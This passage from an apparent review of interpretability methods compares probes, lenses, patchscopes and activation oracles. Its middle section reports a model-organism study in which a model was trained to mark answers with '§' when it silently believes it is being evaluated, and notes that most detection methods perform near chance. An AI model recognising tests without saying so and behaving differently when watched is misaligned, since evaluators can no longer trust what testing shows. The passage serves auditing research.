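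Comparing 80% with 33% exaggerates the gap. The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter, using 1,000 words for each count that occurred often enough, plus 1,000 words without the letter. The probe for a rare letter such as "q" may have only two classes, zero and one, so guessing would be right half the time. The average over all letters therefore includes easier problems than the models' task of choosing among 1, 2 and 3.

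It is also unclear whether the model had computed the count. Datta and colleagues used no control task, reasoning that using different words for training and testing already prevents memorisation. It does, but a probe could still learn that longer words tend to contain more of a given letter. Or the states might encode the spelling, and the probe might do the counting. A baseline given only the word's length and a probe on an untrained model would help rule out these explanations.

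To see where the right answer disappeared, Datta and colleagues turned to the logit lens. At each layer they measured

gap = probability of the model's eventual answer − probability of the correct answer

In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP added about 4 percentage points to the gap, the last layer's attention added 9, and the last MLP added 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last MLP added almost all of the increase, about 7.5 points. The researchers conclude that these late components actively suppress the correct answer.

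The gap alone cannot show that the model suppressed the correct answer. Datta and colleagues calculated it only for prompts that the model got wrong, so it had to be positive at the final layer. In earlier layers, a logit lens often gives both numbers a very low probability, which makes the gap small. The gap could then grow because the probability of "1" rose, even if the correct number had never been the more likely of the two. If the wrong answer's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.50 and the right answer's from 0.01 to 0.25, the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.25, although the right answer has become 25 times more likely. Showing suppression would require a fall in the correct answer's own score.

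The researchers found some independent support by copying activations from one prompt into another with a different word or letter. They measured whether this restored the model's preference for the first prompt's correct count. For one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B, copying the activation instead reduced that preference by about 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs, so at least one component appears to work against the right answer. But the test used only prompts where the model favored the correct count, so it does not show that the same head causes the errors.

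The probe suggested that information about the count was available at the word, and the lens showed how the model came to favor a particular wrong number in the last layers. Neither method alone would have shown whether the information about the count could affect the answer.

### Several readers and a known answer

A fair comparison also needs a reliable record of what the model recognised on each prompt. Such a record is hard to get for evaluation awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and asking about it changes the prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to produce such a record.

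Qwen3.5-27B was fine-tuned on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most discussion of tests from the fine-tuned model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. The sign had no earlier connection with evaluation, so methods built on the original model had no information about its new meaning.

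With a system prompt identifying it as one of these models, the trained model wrote § in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, and in 14.8% of its answers to real users' messages. Telling it that it was being evaluated raised the second figure to 62.1%, and telling it that it was not lowered the rate to below 1% on every dataset in that comparison. But the sign mainly indicates that the model recognised a test-like question. It appeared on 72% of the prompts where the original model had remarked that the question looked like a test, compared with 17% of the other prompts. It appeared on 11% of the prompts where the original model had suspected that the user was testing it, compared with 24% of the others.

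Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the hidden states that preceded it. They tested ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens with fixed lists of words about evaluation and deployment, and an activation oracle asked which of the two situations the model believed it was in. All the methods did best just before the model began to reason. The table gives the AUC of each method's best version, where 0.5 is chance.

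| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' messages | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| Harmful requests with added signs of a test | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Agent tasks edited to hint at a test | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The lens has the highest median, but this is weak evidence that it is the best method. The researchers selected the best of 22 lens scores and the best of ten probes using the same four sets of prompts, so luck probably raised both medians. The reasoning problems are also a poor test. Some of those prompts begin with "Answer" and others with "Make", and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, better than any of the methods. Without that set, the median would be 0.527 for the same probe, 0.657 for the same lens score and 0.562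 for the oracle. On the last set, all three were close to chance.

The oracle's training seems to have added little. When the researchers could choose the best readout for each, the oracle reached a median of 0.632 and the same model without that training reached 0.580.

The hidden states may still have contained the information despite these results. The best probe was trained on passages in which the original model discussed being tested, and silently recognising a test may look different. Training a probe directly on the sign would show how much of the information the states contain. The researchers deliberately gave none of the methods information about the sign, since an auditor of an ordinary model would have no such label.

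One of the probes that failed to predict the sign could still change how often it appeared, so a direction can influence a behavior without predicting which prompts normally produce it. The probe's direction was the average difference between 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". On real users' messages its AUC was 0.477, slightly below chance. But adding the direction to the hidden states at six layers raised the rate of § on such messages from 14.8% to 37.5%, and subtracting it at a similar set of layers lowered the rate to 0.9%. Nadaf found the same mismatch between influence and readout when using the logit lens on function vectors.

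### The methods side by side

The table lists the results of these comparisons. Numbers in the same row are comparable only if they come from the same experiment, as the evaluation awareness numbers do. An AUC does not specify a cutoff, so an auditor cannot tell from it how many false alarms or missed cases to expect.

| | Linear probe | Lens | Patchscopes | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
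| Labels needed | For image facts, 100 examples to beat chance and about 5,000 for the full benefit | None to build the Jacobian lens; a word list to score it | None | None for a new question |
| Cost | One small classifier per property and layer | 1,000 unlabelled texts to build the Jacobian lens | A text of up to 20 tokens for each pair of layers | A fine-tuned copy of the model, run for each question |
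| Chance level | Known from the labels, such as 12% for color | AUC of 0.5 with a fixed word list | Rises with the number of layers tried | AUC of 0.5 for a forced choice |
| Errors naming a currency | 82% | Not tested | 49% | Not tested |
| Median AUC for evaluation awareness | 0.661 | 0.717 | Not tested | 0.632 |
| Ability to surprise | None: 0% on capitals missing from its labels | Not tested, because the word lists were fixed | Named 62% of capitals without a list | Not tested, because it had two options |
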